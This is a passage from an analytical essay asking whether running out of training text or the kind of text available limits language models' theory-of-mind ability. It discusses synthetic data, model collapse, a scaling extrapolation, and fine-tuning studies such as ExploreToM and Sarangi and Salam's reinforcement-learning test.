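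The style of the new text matters for theory of mind. A Wikipedia-style version of a quarrel between two sisters would probably record what happened but omit most of what each sister thought the other knew. Inserted explanations are more promising because they could state what a novelist leaves the reader to infer. After "Tom went straight to the drawer", for example, an explanation could add that he expected to find his letter there. But a model can write this only if it already understands Tom's behaviour, so its explanations would make existing knowledge easier to learn. They would also add the model's mistakes about people to the training text.

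Rewriting training text can also save computing power. According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a controlled comparison from 2025 found that training was five to ten times faster when rephrased text made up about 30% of the training data.

The best-known objection to machine-written text is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and several other groups found that models can deteriorate when they learn from the output of earlier models. One reason is that rare content disappears. Suppose one story in a million contains a character who realizes that her friend has misunderstood someone's silence. If a model that has learned the right frequencies writes a million new stories, there is a 37% chance that none contains such a character. In that case, a second model trained only on these stories would have no example to learn from. Common plots would survive,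 so the text would become more conventional with each generation of models.

The usual reply is that developers can keep the human text when they add generated text. Kim and colleagues (2025) had a small model write new text, then trained another model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did better than the one that wrote the text. They also cite a finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) that self-generated text can help in limited circumstances, but criticize that study for comparing models trained with different amounts of data and computing power.

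Their experiment covers only one round of copying, and they knew for certain which text was human. On the web, developers often can't tell which pages people wrote. Collapse is therefore avoidable in a controlled mixture, but there is still a risk of losing some unusual material, which theory of mind depends on more than most abilities do.

### Other data and reinforcement learning

Some other kinds of data are plentiful. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with computer code without making it worse at language tasks. Adding code even improved its performance on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks, perhaps because training on programs teaches a model to keep track of changing states, a skill it also needs to follow John's book from the box to the basket. But most current models already train on code, so they probably already have this gain.

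Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to about 1,350 trillion, together more than three times the text on the indexed web. Video would also supply some of what writing leaves out, such as glances and the length of pauses. Private messages contain a lot of discussion of what other people think, but using them would delay the date when training text runs out by only about a year and a half, and would seriously compromise privacy. A model trained on video might learn more about minds, but its success would no longer be evidence about what models can learn from text alone.

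Developers have moved computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning. According to Transformer, each new GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend, but it used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training. The comparison covers only each model's final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more computing power than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

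Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary, with GPT-6 again using more computing power than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI learned to scale up post-training. Even if it was right, part of the increase would go to reinforcement learning, which needs problems and a way to check the answers rather than trillions of tokens of human writing. Reinforcement learning therefore relieves the shortage of text most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but few questions about what people think can be checked this way.

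### A simple extrapolation

Suppose first that text is the only thing theory of mind needs. Trott and colleagues found that accuracy on the false-belief passages rises by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Their best model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, was right in 74.5% of the passages, and people in 82.7%. If the trend continues from this model,

accuracy = 74.5 + 8 × log₁₀(*N* / 13 billion)

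and it reaches 82.7 when *N* is about 140 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model needs about 3 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the effective stock. OLMo 2 actually used about 385 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the larger model would need 54 trillion tokens, which is still only about an eighth of the stock. On this calculation, models would match people long before the text ran out.

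The answer changes a great deal with the starting point, however. The table repeats the calculation for other models in the earlier comparisons.

| Starting point | Accuracy | Parameters needed | Tokens needed, at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters, finished | 74.5% | 140 billion | 3 trillion |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, before mid-training | 73% | 520 billion | 10 trillion |
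| OLMo 2, 13 billion, before mid-training | 64% | 2.8 trillion | 57 trillion |
| Weakest of the seven larger models, assuming 70 billion | 57.8% | 91 trillion | 1,800 trillion |

The last row requires more than four times the effective stock. Starting from the best of 41 models is optimistic, because part of its lead may come from luck or from a feature of its training that a larger model would not share.

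The trend is also uncertain. Its standard error is two points, so the true value could plausibly be from four to twelve points per tenfold increase in size. With the same starting point of 74.5%, that range puts the required size between about 60 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters. Size, amount of text and instruction tuning together explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy among the models. The finished OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters did worse than the one with 13 billion, and none of the models with about 70 billion beat the 13-billion model either.

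GPT-3 is a clearer counterexample. With 175 billion parameters, it is already larger than the extrapolation requires, but its base version got only 60.4% right. It trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, so a shortage of text may explain its low score. Yet Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of training tokens across their 41 models. The comparison of saved checkpoints suggests that text matters when the model is large enough, but nobody has measured how many points a tenfold increase in text adds, so we can't calculate how much running out of new text would limit accuracy.

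Even a model that reached 82.7% might do so partly by choosing the object's first location more often after the word "thinks". The extrapolation also doesn't cover harder abilities, such as inferring what someone believes from how they play a game.

### Replacing more text with better-chosen stories

If rare situations are the problem, developers could write them on purpose. Sclar and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a model gets wrong. It records who sees each event in a story, so the right answers are always known, and a language model can then turn the outline into more natural prose. On some sets of these stories, GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was never right. The scores are low partly because the program searches for failures, so they don't measure how the models would do on ordinary stories.

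Sclar and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the stories, and its accuracy on ToMi, the older collection of template stories, rose by 27 percentage points. That is a larger gain than the trend among open models predicts for a thousandfold increase in parameters, and it took a tiny fraction of the text used in pre-training. But ToMi's stories, like the training stories, are about people who move objects and leave rooms. The model may have learned to handle this plot in general without learning much about beliefs in other settings.

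Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far such training carries over. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 900 questions each from ExploreToM, HiToM (template stories with nested beliefs) and FANToM (conversations that people join and leave). The model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for using the right format.

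The model improved greatly on the kinds of question it was trained on, with accuracy on FANToM's false-belief questions rising from 27% to 91.5%. This gain may mean less than it seems, judging by the HiToM results. The model in the table was trained only on questions with one to three levels of belief.

| Levels of belief | Before training, reasoning step by step | After training on HiToM |
|---|---|---|
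| 1 | 66% | 73% |
| 2 | 48% | 78% |
| 3 | 29% | 87% |
| 4 | 34% | 94% |

A reader who works out what each character believes should find one level easiest and four levels hardest. After training, the model did best on four levels, although it had never been trained on them. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had learned statistical patterns in how the stories are built.

Its skill also did not transfer to other tests. On OpenToM, which it had not been trained on, the trained versions scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. The model barely improved on FANToM questions that asked for a list of everyone who knew some fact in a conversation, even after training on other questions about such conversations. Training on ExploreToM alone lowered its accuracy on FANToM's usual questions from 27% to 14.5%.

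Sarangi and Salam tested one small model with at most 2,700 training questions, so a larger model or a wider range of stories might do better. They cite more encouraging results from Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can raise theory-of-mind scores, though it is unclear how well those gains generalize. ExploreToM and Sarangi and Salam's study both trained models that had already been pre-trained. Mixing varied stories about beliefs into the trillions of tokens of pre-training might work better, because the model would learn from them alongside letters, arguments and jokes that depend on the same knowledge.

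### Whether quantity or kind is the tighter limit

For simple false-belief stories, the kind of text probably limits performance more than the amount. OLMo 2 still made mistakes about Mary's beliefs after training on five trillion tokens, and another five trillion from similar web pages would seldom state that people know where they have just put something. Repetition, ensembles and rewriting all reuse the same web pages, so they would mostly preserve this gap.

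The two limits are linked because a larger collection of text also contains more rare stories. GPT-3's low score suggests that a model can have too little text to learn theory of mind, and a new kind of situation might appear often enough to learn from only in a much larger collection. Running out of new text would also make larger models less worthwhile to train, and size is the one factor that predicted accuracy across the 41 open models. The quantity of text would become the tighter limit if the most pessimistic row of the extrapolation were right, but that row starts from an unusually weak model, and the rows for better models leave most of the stock of text unused.

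Choosing better text is harder than collecting more. The experiments with generated stories show that a model can master one kind of story without improving on others, and more stories with the same plot would not fix this. Developers would need stories that differ in why people are mistaken, how others find out and what everyone does next. People are still the best source of such stories, so the remaining human text is more valuable for theory of mind than its share of the total suggests.
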